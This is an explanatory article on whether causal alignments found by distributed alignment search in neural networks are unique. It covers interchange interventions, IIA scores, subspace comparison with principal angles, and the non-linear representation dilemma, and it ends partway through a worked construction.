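# Are Causal Alignments Found by Gradient Descent Unique? Identifiability in Mechanistic Interpretability

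## What a causal alignment is and how gradient descent finds one

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network by working out what computation it performs. Anyone with the network's weights can trace every multiplication, but people learn very little from a trace of several billion multiplications. Researchers therefore propose a short algorithm with a few named variables and ask whether the network carries it out. A causal alignment pairs each variable in that algorithm with some part of the network's internal activity. To test the pairing, a researcher changes the variable in the algorithm, makes the matching change inside the network, and compares the outputs.

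Since 2023 researchers have been able to find such pairings by gradient descent, the optimisation procedure that also trains the networks. The search returns one pairing that passes the test. Identifiability, loosely, is the question of whether another pairing or algorithm would have passed just as well.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as short pieces, called tokens, through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it produces a list of numbers called activations. Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 activations per token. Each list is a vector, or a point in a space with 4,096 axes, one for each neuron.

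Single neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron often helps represent several concepts. A direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, is usually a better unit. The position of an activation vector along a direction is a single number, and several directions span a subspace. In the classic example from word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is roughly equal to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender.

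The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases and holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute, but the strong version, that all features are, has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week on a circle, and some recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric layers. A two-dimensional linear subspace can capture the circle, but no rotation of the axes separates the layers. This matters because the standard search looks only for linear subspaces. Non-linear maps avoid that limit but introduce a different problem.

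### An algorithm as a causal graph

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for each variable that computes its value from the variables whose arrows point to it. The standard small example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists used to study relational reasoning before anyone gave it to a neural network. The input is four objects, x1 to x4, and the correct answer is

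(x1 == x2) == (x3 == x4)

The answer is True if the pairs (x1, x2) and (x3, x4) both match or neither does, and False otherwise. The natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, left equality (whether x1 equals x2) and right equality (whether x3 equals x4), and outputs True when they have the same value.

Other algorithms give the same answers. One computes left equality early and leaves x3 and x4 alone until the final step. Another carries the identity of x1 forward and does all the comparing at the end. Since all of them are right on every input, we can distinguish them only by changing an intermediate variable partway through the computation.

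### One interchange intervention by hand

An interchange intervention makes such a change in a controlled way. It runs the model on a base input but sets one variable to the value that variable has on a different, source input. Many papers call this activation patching, though Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that others also use the name for ablations, which erase activations.

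In their worked example, the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), so left equality is True, right equality is False, and the output is False. The source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), so left equality is False, right equality is True, and the output is again False. Copying right equality from the source into the base changes it to True while left equality stays True, so the algorithm outputs True.

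Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand. In its first hidden layer, neurons 1 to 4 depend only on the first pair of shapes and neurons 5 to 8 only on the second pair, so the alignment pairs left equality with neurons 1 to 4 and right equality with neurons 5 to 8. We run the network on the source and record neurons 5 to 8. Then we run it on the base, overwrite neurons 5 to 8 with the recorded values, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. The network must now output True to match the algorithm.

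This pair of inputs is useful because both give False when left alone. A swap that had no effect would leave the output at False, and copying all eight neurons, or whole-state patching, would reproduce the source's answer, which is also False. But the pair cannot show whether neurons 5 to 8 carry right equality or left equality. If they carried left equality, the swap would make both variables False, and the output would again be True. Distinguishing the two requires different inputs, such as a base in which both pairs of shapes match and a source in which only the second pair does. Copying right equality then leaves the output at True, while copying left equality changes it to False.

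With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, hence 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable, and 531,441 more in which two sources set both variables at once. The hand-built network agrees with the algorithm on every one. The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment. Write N for the network, A for the algorithm, and τ for the translation from activations to values of the variables. For every input x and every intervention i under consideration, causal abstraction requires

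τ(N with i applied, run on x) = A with τ(i) applied, run on τ(x)

In a causal alignment, intervening in the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same outcome as translating first and then intervening in the algorithm.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every intervention, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the fraction of tested interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Here are four example interventions on right equality, with letters for objects and invented outputs for the network.

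| Base | Source | Algorithm after the swap | Network after the swap | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C | C, A, B, B | True | True | yes |
| A, B, C, C | A, A, B, C | True | False | no |
| A, A, B, B | B, C, A, C | False | False | yes |
| A, B, B, C | A, A, C, B | True | True | yes |

Three of the four agree, so the IIA is 0.75. The last row is weak evidence, however. Right equality is False in both its base and its source, so the swap should change nothing, and a network unaffected by the swap would also pass. If half of all sources share the base's value for right equality, an alignment with no effect scores 0.50. Whole-state patching also scores 0.50 if left equality agrees between base and source half the time. For this task, then, an IIA near 0.50 is no better than that of an alignment with no effect, and 0.75 is halfway between that baseline and a perfect score.

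### Distributed alignment search

Before 2023, researchers mostly looked for alignments by trying groups of neurons. The number of possible groups grows very fast with the size of the network, and the right alignment may not be with a group of neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a network with two hidden neurons that computes the logical AND of two bits to show the second problem. Its first layer rotates the input by 20 degrees, and it outputs True when the hidden values h1 and h2 add up to more than 1.8.

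The algorithm stores the first bit in one variable and the second bit in another, then takes their AND. One candidate alignment assigns the first bit to h1. To test it with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), we copy h1 from the source into the base run, which should turn the output to True. But h1 is 0.60 on the source and h2 is 0.94 on the base, so they add up to 1.54 and the network outputs False. The alignment fails even though the network solves the task perfectly. The network stores the bits along axes that match neither neuron, and rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees recovers them exactly. If we copy the first rotated coordinate from the source and rotate forward again, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs True.

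In a two-neuron example one can see the right rotation by eye. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds it by training:

1. Choose the algorithm and the variable to locate, for example left equality.
2. Choose a site, meaning a layer and a token position, and a number k of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
3. Start with a random rotation of the activation space and reserve the first k rotated coordinates for the variable.
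4. Draw a base and a source input, run the network on each as far as the site, and rotate both activation vectors.
5. Replace the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector. Leave the others as they are.
6. Rotate back and let the network finish its computation.
7. Make the same swap in the algorithm and take its output as the label. The loss is the cross-entropy, which grows as the network puts less probability on that label.
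8. Change the rotation a little in the direction that lowers the loss, keep the network's own weights frozen, and go back to step 4 with new inputs.

Steps 4 to 6 fit in one line. Let Q be the matrix whose k columns are the directions of the subspace, each of length one and at right angles to the rest. The patched vector is

h_new = h_base + Q(Qᵀh_source − Qᵀh_base)

Multiplying by Qᵀ extracts the k coordinates inside the subspace, and multiplying by Q maps the difference between the source and base coordinates back to the full space. The component orthogonal to the subspace keeps its base value. To locate two variables at once, the researcher assigns each a separate block of coordinates and picks a source for each.

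The result is a finding about the network because the weights are frozen, so training can only choose which directions to swap and cannot teach the network the algorithm. But the loss depends only on the final output, so any rotation whose swaps produce the right outputs satisfies it, regardless of how the change reaches the output.

### The first results

The original experiments used networks that are tiny by present standards, but researchers still compare later results with them. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality until it had perfect accuracy on unseen objects, then ran DAS with three different algorithms that each solve the task. The table gives the best IIA over several network and subspace sizes, next to the result from the better of two methods restricted to whole neurons.

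| Intermediate variables | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Whole neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right equality | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of x1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

These scores are biased upward because each is the best of three random starts and was measured on the data that trained the rotation, but the differences between the rows are still large. The algorithm that stores the identity of x1 stayed near chance, so DAS did not confirm every algorithm it was given. The other two passed, and they are compatible because a network that computes both equalities also computes the left one. Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the subspace for left equality to test whether it actually stored the objects' identities. The IIA for x1 was 0.50 or 0.51, which suggests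 that the subspace represents a relation between the objects rather than their identities.

Their other experiment had a different result. It used BERT, a 2018 language model, further trained on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The model had to decide whether the first sentence entails the second. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", and a negation reverses the relation. The algorithm had one variable for negation and one for the relation between the two words. At layer 9, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. But when Geiger and colleagues searched inside the subspace for the word relation, they found that it split almost perfectly, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, into parts that held the identities of the two words. The perfect score was therefore compatible with BERT storing the two words separately at that layer and comparing them only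 later, which is apparently what it did.

### Boundless DAS

DAS leaves the researcher to guess k. A representation with 1,024 dimensions allows 1,024 values, each with a training run of its own. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size of the subspace trainable. Their boundless DAS gives every rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that fixes how much of it comes from the source. For a variable whose block runs from boundary b1 to boundary b2, coordinate number n has the weight

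sigmoid((n − b1)/β) × sigmoid((b2 − n)/β)

The weight changes smoothly from close to 1 between the boundaries to close to 0 outside them, so gradient descent can adjust the boundaries along with the rotation. The constant β shrinks during training, which turns the gradual transition into a sharp cutoff.

Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca. They gave the model a price range and an amount and told it to say yes only if the amount lay within the range. It answered correctly 85 percent of the time. Two of the candidate algorithms check the range's boundaries. One has a single variable for whether the amount exceeds the lower bound, and it reached an IIA of 0.90. The other adds a variable for the upper bound and reached 0.86. An algorithm that measures the distance from the middle of the range reached 0.70, and one that stores the range as a unit reached 0.72. With random rotations, the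 boundary algorithms score about 0.50 and the other two about 0.60, so the gap between the two pairs is wider relative to these baselines than in the raw scores. In successful runs, each variable took up only 5 to 10 percent of the space. A rotation trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 worked equally well on the range from $2.51 to $5.51.

The search can also fail to find an alignment. When 17 and 25 are added, the ones column produces a carry of 1. If that carry is replaced with the carry of 0 from 30 + 47, the answer should change from 42 to 32. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a boundless DAS search for this kind of carry in two versions of a language model, using four-digit sums. The learned subspaces covered about half of the 4,096 dimensions, yet the IIA on 64 unseen pairs was only 1.6 percent (one success) for one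 version and 12.5 percent (eight successes) for the other. Such a failure does not prove that the carry is absent. As Wu and colleagues point out, the search would miss a strongly non-linear representation, and the researcher may have proposed the wrong algorithm.

### The method in current use

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that DAS was the best of the methods they compared for locating a variable. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features without any algorithm to guide them, did no better than raw neurons.

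Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to find out how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They looked for the starting month, the offset and the answer as separate variables at the last token. For example, copying the starting month from a question about October into "two months after April" should give December. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, swapping the starting month or the offset worked more than 95 percent of the time, using subspaces of only 8 of the thousands of dimensions available. Immediately after that block, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points and the answer could be swapped instead, so the block evidently combines the two inputs.

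In addition to computing those scores, Feucht and colleagues patched activations from the plain sum "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model answered February, the fourteenth month if you keep counting past December. Patching from months into sums made it output 14. Although the model represents months on a circle elsewhere, these results suggest that it does this calculation by ordinary addition and then converts the sum to a month, which a single search for a "month" variable could not have established.

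### Indirect object identification

Hierarchical equality is an artificial task for toy networks. Its counterpart for real language models is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO). John is the subject (S), and the two occurrences of his name are S1 and S2. A simple algorithm solves the task: find all the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

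GPT-2 small does this well. Across 100,000 prompts, it scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues also measured the logit difference, which averaged 3.56. This is the raw score for the correct name minus the raw score for the other one, before the model converts scores to probabilities. The measure is popular because it registers partial effects. For example, it can show that an intervention halved the difference even if the model still answers "Mary".

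Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Some heads detect at S2 that the name has occurred before. Others use this signal at the end of the prompt to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Unexpectedly, some "backup" heads do almost nothing until someone disables the heads that normally copy the name, and then copy it instead. So the mechanism a researcher finds in GPT-2 small depends partly on the intervention used to look for it.

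IOI can be written as a causal graph in which one variable records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. In the base prompt, about Mary and John, it came second, so the algorithm outputs the first name. In the source prompt "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", it came first. Copying the position variable from the source into the base should make the network output "John", which is the wrong answer to the base prompt and does not appear in the source. IOI remains a standard test bed. *MIB* includes it, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the prompts on which GPT-2 small fails.

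### What a high score leaves open

A high IIA shows that swapping one particular subspace, at one site, has the effects that one algorithm predicts on the inputs tried. It doesn't show how many other subspaces, sites or algorithms would score as well, because gradient descent stops at a good solution without searching for others. Both 2023 papers report the best score from three random starts, which doesn't show whether the runs found the same subspace. Wu and colleagues wrote that an IIA of 100 percent would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), which itself uses DAS, goes further and warns that a subspace can meet the training objective without being the model's mechanism.

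## Deciding when two alignments count as the same

Suppose three runs of DAS on the same network, site and variable all reach an IIA near 1. The three matrices will differ in almost every entry. Some of that difference is meaningless, because very different matrices can produce exactly the same swap. The rest may mean the runs found different parts of the network. Before asking whether an alignment is unique, a researcher has to decide which differences to ignore.

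### Identifiability, in statistics and for alignments

Statisticians met this problem long before anyone tried to interpret neural networks. A statistical model has parameters θ, and each value of θ implies a probability distribution P(θ) over the data. The model is identifiable if

P(θ1) = P(θ2) implies θ1 = θ2

so that unlimited data would settle the parameters. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with coin tosses. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal it. But suppose a computer simulates each toss by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads when the number is above zero. The probability of heads now depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69 percent heads, and so does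 a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6. The ratio is identifiable, but μ and σ are not. A better estimation method would not help, since the ambiguity is in the model and not in the way anyone fits it.

The strict definition, which requires θ1 = θ2, is often too strict. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) argues that it would separate models that mean the same thing, and instead requires only that θ1 be equivalent to θ2 under a stated notion of equivalence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to interpretability, where the evidence determines a class of hypotheses but not which member is correct.

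For alignments, the evidence is the set of outcomes of interchange interventions. Take a fixed algorithm, network and site, and a stated set of inputs and interventions. The alignment is identifiable if any two alignments that pass the test differ only by changes that the researcher has declared harmless. The declaration should come before the comparison, or one could make any alignment unique by calling every observed difference harmless. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proposes a similar question for learned representations in general, namely whether all maximisers of a learning objective share the properties we want. (Different algorithms that fit the same network are a further source of ambiguity.)

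### Rotating the axes inside a subspace

The first harmless change follows from the formula for a swap, which Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, write as

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Here h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, and P is the earlier matrix Q with its k columns. Rotating these columns within the subspace multiplies P on the right by a k × k rotation matrix R. Since RRᵀ is the identity,

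(PR)(PR)ᵀ = PRRᵀPᵀ = PPᵀ

and the swap stays the same.

In a three-dimensional example, the base vector is (1, 2, 3), the source vector is (5, 0, 7), and the subspace is the plane of the first two axes. The swap copies the source's first two coordinates into the base and gives (5, 0, 3). Rotating the plane's axes by 45 degrees gives new axes (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2. Source minus base is (4, −2, 4), which has components √2 and −3√2 along these axes. The two components combine to (4, −2, 0), and adding that to the base gives (5, 0, 3) again.

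The DAS loss depends on P only through the swap, so it has the same value for every R. DAS can therefore determine a subspace but not the axes within it. Mueller and colleagues train only the k columns of P, rather than the whole rotation of the activation space, to save computation. With k = 8, those columns still have 28 degrees of freedom that do not affect any swap of the whole subspace. Boundless DAS partly removes this freedom during training because its gradual weights treat coordinates near a boundary differently, but the freedom returns once the cutoff is sharp.

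Factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors, has the same difficulty. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, if the factors are uncorrelated Gaussian variables with equal variance, rotating them and applying the opposite rotation to their weights leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Independent component analysis removes the ambiguity by assuming the factors are independent and not Gaussian. DAS makes no such assumption, so the axes it returns depend on where training started.

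Arbitrary axes are harmless as long as nobody interprets them. A researcher who labels the first column "tens digit" and the second "ones digit" makes a claim that the search did not test. Joshi and colleagues list sparsity and statistical independence among the constraints that could single out particular axes. Another option is a more detailed algorithm whose variables occupy separate parts of the subspace. The second search in BERT did this by splitting the subspace for the word relation into parts for the two words, but the axes within each part were still arbitrary.

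### Relabelling a variable's values

A change to the algorithm can also be harmless. In hierarchical equality, we can replace left equality with left inequality, which is True when x1 and x2 differ, and change the final rule so that the output is True when left inequality and right equality have different values. Every interchange intervention then has the same outcome as before. DAS cannot distinguish between the two versions because it copies activations from a source run without specifying which ones stand for True. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that DAS mostly ignores how to construct the translation τ from activations to values.

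A relabelling must be one-to-one. Numbering the months from 1 to 12 is a relabelling, but grouping them into quarters is not, because January and February would have the same value and the algorithm could no longer compute which month comes six months later.

Whether a relabelling is harmless also depends on which interventions are used. For the weekday questions alone, it makes no difference whether Monday is 1 or 5, but it does when activations from those questions are patched into plain sums. When Feucht and colleagues did this, Llama's answers were consistently 4 higher than they had expected with Monday as 1. They switched to Monday = 5 for this experiment, and say that they do not understand how the model numbers the days. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general point with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet.

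### Measuring whether two runs found the same subspace

To see whether two runs differ by more than a choice of axes, we have to compare subspaces rather than matrices. The two pairs of axes in the example above span the same plane, but the squared differences between the entries of their matrices add up to 1.17.

Principal angles avoid this problem. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace runs out of directions. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of AᵀB, where the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces.

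Let e1, e2 and e3 be the unit vectors along the three axes. Compare the plane spanned by e1 and e2 with the plane spanned by e1 and (e2 + e3)/√2. The products of their columns are

| | e1 | (e2 + e3)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| **e1** | 1 | 0 |
| **e2** | 0 | 0.707 |

This matrix is diagonal, so its singular values are 1 and 0.707, and the principal angles are 0 and 45 degrees. The planes share the direction e1 and are tilted relative to each other around it.

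*On the sensitivity of the subspace predictor to behavioral perturbations* (2026) connects the angles to the entry-by-entry comparison. If we first rotate the axes of one subspace to match the other as closely as possible, the sum of squared differences is 2k − 2(cos θ1 + … + cos θk). This gives 0.59 for the two tilted planes and 0 for the two sets of axes in a single plane. Without that rotation, the two sets of axes in the single plane scored 1.17, so they looked further apart than two planes tilted by 45 degrees.

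Any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line, so the angle of 0 in this example is not evidence of agreement. Chance overlap matters in larger spaces too. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space, the squared cosines average k/n. This is about 0.002 for 8 dimensions out of 4,096, but 0.5 for subspaces with half as many dimensions as the full space, like those from the search for a carry. Two subspaces of that size would overlap heavily even if they were unrelated.

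Feucht and colleagues, who trained DAS separately on months, weekdays, hours and sums, therefore compared their average cosines with those of 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. Around layers 16 to 20, the subspaces for the answer overlapped far more across tasks than the random pairs did, which supports their conclusion that the tasks share a mechanism. *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) builds a similar baseline from the angles between a subspace and random directions, and counts an angle as large only if it exceeds a low percentile of those angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular, so even an angle of 70 degrees can be a sign that two subspaces are related, though not that they are the same.

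An average cosine of 1 can mean that a smaller subspace lies inside a larger one, so runs with k = 4 and k = 8 may reach it even though they found different subspaces. For subspaces of equal size, the largest angle is the strictest measure, because it is zero exactly when the two coincide (*Improved Analysis of the Accelerated Noisy Power Method*, 2026).

A large angle between two runs' subspaces shows that the runs swap different parts of the activation, but not that either is wrong. With the base and source vectors from before, the tilted plane gives (5, 3, 4), while the original plane gave (5, 0, 3). If later layers use only the first coordinate, the outputs are identical and both planes get the same IIA. A small angle doesn't prove the runs right either, since a search can return the same wrong subspace every time.

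### Which changes preserve every abstraction on the same blocks

Rotations are not the only harmless change inside a subspace. We can stretch or bend its coordinates in any reversible way, and copying all of them from the source will still install the same activations. Causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden causes from data such as images, already accepts this kind of ambiguity. Its usual aim is to recover each hidden variable up to its position in the list and a reversible function of its value. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes this as

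Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j))

where Z* are the true variables, π reorders them and each ψ_j is reversible. If the causal graph is also unknown, its nodes must follow the same reordering, as in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023). A weaker version, block identifiability, recovers groups of variables and allows the coordinates within each group to mix. A DAS subspace is a block in this sense, because only the whole of it has a fixed meaning.

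Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out how far such changes can go for constructive abstractions, in which every variable of the algorithm has its own block of low-level coordinates. A function computes the variable from that block alone, and setting the whole block to fixed values amounts to setting the variable. The alignment for the hand-built hierarchical equality network has this form. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stricter form that also matches each rule of the algorithm with a part of the low-level model.

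Let T be any reversible change of coordinates. The theorem of Zaghw and colleagues states that T preserves every constructive abstraction on the given blocks exactly when

T = σ ∘ D

Here D applies a reversible function within each block, and σ then permutes the coordinates, moving each one only to a position that allows the same set of values. Each block moves with its coordinates, so the researcher has to update the alignment to match.

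If T has this form, we can undo the permutation and the change within each block, then compute the variable as before, which proves one direction. The proof of the converse uses an algorithm whose variables store the complete contents of the blocks. If this algorithm's alignment still holds after T is applied, each original block must be recoverable from a single new block, so T cannot have mixed the blocks.

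Their smallest counterexample has two bits, x1 and x2, each its own block. The new coordinates are y1 = x1 ⊕ x2 and y2 = x2, where ⊕ (XOR) gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. The table shows what happens to the intervention that sets x1 to 0.

| x1, x2 | y1, y2 | x1, x2 after the intervention | y1, y2 after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
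| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The intervention always writes a 0 in the old coordinates, but in the new ones it copies y2 into y1, so the value it writes depends on the current state. The change of coordinates loses no information, and every prediction remains correct if we translate the interventions too. But the two variables no longer have separate blocks, because recovering x1 takes both y1 and y2, and recovering x2 also takes y2.

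A change that mixes blocks need not ruin every algorithm, however. Take four bits in two blocks, {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}, and an algorithm with the variables x1 ⊕ x2 and x3 ⊕ x4. Now add x3 to both coordinates of the first block:

(y1, y2, y3, y4) = (x1 ⊕ x3, x2 ⊕ x3, x3, x4)

This mixes the blocks, so it is outside the theorem's class. But y1 ⊕ y2 still equals x1 ⊕ x2, because x3 appears twice and cancels. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), and the first variable is 1 in both cases. Setting x1 and x2 to fixed values now writes bits that depend on x3, but the XOR of those bits does not depend on x3. An algorithm that stored x1 itself would fail, because recovering x1 requires y3, which is in the other block.

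The cancellation is possible because the variable discards most of the information in its block. This is usual with DAS, where left equality has only two values but its subspace may have many dimensions. Two alignments that differ by a change of the form σ ∘ D are interchangeable for any algorithm on those blocks. If they differ by some other change, they may still be equally good for the one algorithm under study, but the researcher has to check this directly.

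### Moving an intervention between autoencoders

Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the theorem with autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They generated artificial inputs of ten numbers from four hidden quantities, s1, u1, s2 and u2. Each autoencoder compressed an input into two blocks of two numbers and processed each block with a separate branch of its decoder. The researchers trained one reference model and ten others, and kept those whose squared reconstruction error was at most 1 percent of the input variance. The reference model and four of the ten met this threshold. The other six had errors of about 10 percent.

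The algorithm included the variables s1 and s2 but not u1 and u2. To set s1 to a new value, the researchers edited the matching block of the reference model as little as possible. They translated the edited block into each of the other models' coordinates with a fitted linear map plus a constant, decoded the result, and compared it with the input the new value would have produced. They did the same for s2, with 5,000 edits for each variable.

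| | Reconstruction error | Error after setting s1 | Error after setting s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.73% | 0.74% | 0.74% |
| Four other models | 0.78–0.79% | 0.93–1.19% | 1.03–1.10% |

The transferred edits were therefore only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points worse than plain reconstruction. It was also clear which blocks matched, since maps between the wrong blocks had errors near 100 percent. But the conditions were favourable. The decoder had the same additive structure as the process that generated the inputs, the researchers used the true values of s1 and s2 to find the matching blocks, and they had excluded the six models that reconstructed poorly.

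The algorithm also did not fully determine the edits. Many settings of a block correspond to the same value of s1, because the block also stores u1, so the researchers chose the setting closest to the current one. An interchange intervention avoids this choice by copying the whole block from a source, but this also copies the source's u1. If u1 affects the output, the swap can have effects that the algorithm does not predict, even when the block is the right one.

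The theorem applies to exact abstractions in which every coordinate belongs to some variable's block. DAS usually meets neither condition, because its IIA is below 1 and it leaves most of the activation space unassigned. More importantly, the theorem takes the blocks and the abstraction as given, so it cannot establish whether DAS found the right block. If the network uses the plane of e1 and e2, the theorem specifies which changes of coordinates are safe for every algorithm built on that block. The 45-degree tilt is not one of them, because it mixes the plane with the third axis. But if one run of DAS returns the original plane and another returns the tilted one, the theorem cannot determine which of them, if either, the network uses.

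## Choosing how flexible the mapping may be

A researcher who suspects that a network stores a variable in a curved shape, which DAS would miss, can replace the rotation with a more flexible reversible function, and the IIA will usually rise. Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel explained in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* why this rise may mean very little. They proved that, with no limit on the function, a perfect alignment exists between almost any network and any algorithm for the same task. They also trained flexible functions that reached close to 100 percent IIA on untrained language models with random weights.

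### Three classes of map

An alignment map φ turns the activation vector at a site into a vector of new coordinates of the same length. Interchange interventions work as in DAS, except that φ replaces the rotation and its inverse, φ⁻¹, converts the new coordinates back to ordinary activations. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of φ, each suited to a different view of how networks store information.

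| Map | Form | Where a variable may be |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | φ(h) = h | In its own set of neurons |
| Linear | φ(h) = Wh, with W orthogonal | In its own linear subspace |
| Non-linear | φ is a reversible residual network | In any shape that the network can straighten out |

The identity map needs no training, but the researchers still had to choose the neurons, which they did greedily. At each step, they gave each variable one more neuron, picking the neurons that lowered the loss most. Using this map amounts to assuming the privileged bases hypothesis, which holds that single neurons are the natural units of representation. Most of the evidence for this hypothesis is indirect, such as unusually large activations that recur in the same few neurons.

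DAS uses the linear map. An orthogonal matrix can reflect the space as well as rotate it, but reflections add no new swaps, because a swap depends only on which subspace it copies.

A reversible residual network, or RevNet, is a neural network whose input one can always recompute exactly from its output. In the usual design, each layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a + F(b)

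b′ = b + G(a′)

where F and G are ordinary small networks. To undo the layer, we compute b = b′ − G(a′) and then a = a′ − F(b). For example, let a = 2, b = 3, F(b) = b² and G(a′) = 2a′. Then a′ = 11 and b′ = 25. Going backwards, 25 − 22 = 3 and 11 − 9 = 2. F and G don't have to be reversible themselves, so they can be as complicated as we like. A RevNet with more layers, or with wider ones, can bend the activation space in more elaborate ways.

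### The theorem and its five assumptions

The theorem concerns the kind of intervention that DAS uses, in which every patched value comes from running the network on some input. It also takes "any algorithm" to mean any algorithm that gives the right answer on every input of the task. For any such algorithm and any network, a perfect alignment exists if five conditions hold:

1. One could write the possible inputs in a list, even an endless one. Texts and digital images satisfy this, but vectors of arbitrary real numbers do not.
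2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, and for each possible output, some activation vector makes the network choose that output without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give every variable a neuron of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
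5. The network itself gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, with probability one, no two inputs collide in a transformer with random weights, even though networks contain many steps that could discard information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a similar result for trained models. If the model's components are smooth, the activations at the last token differ for every prompt after any finite number of gradient descent steps, with probability one. They also compared billions of pairs of prompts in six language models and found no collisions. Both proofs treat activations as exact real numbers, so rounding could in principle merge two of them.

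The condition on outputs can fail. Some language models cannot rank certain tokens first, whatever the activations, because the final layer has too few dimensions to separate every token from the rest. Such tokens seem to be rare in practice.

### The construction on four inputs

The proof builds φ by hand, and we can follow it on a network with only four possible inputs. Each input is two bits, a and b, and the correct output is 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. At the site we care about, the network has two neurons. The first, h1, already equals the correct output, and the second, h2, is a copy of a. The remaining layers output 1 when h1 is greater than 0.5 and ignore h2.

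The algorithm we want to align with this network stores a in a variable V at this site and later compares it with b. This describes the network incorrectly, because the network has finished comparing the bits before this site and never reads its copy of a again.

| a, b | h1, h2 | New coordinates z1, z2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 4, 4 |

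The construction goes as follows:

1. Give each activation vector a pair of new coordinates, so that z1 alone is enough to tell which input the network received, and so is z2. Reserve z1 for V and leave z2 as the spare.
2. Define how to read V from z1. If z1 is 1 or 2, then V is 0, and if z1 is 3 or 4, then V is 1.
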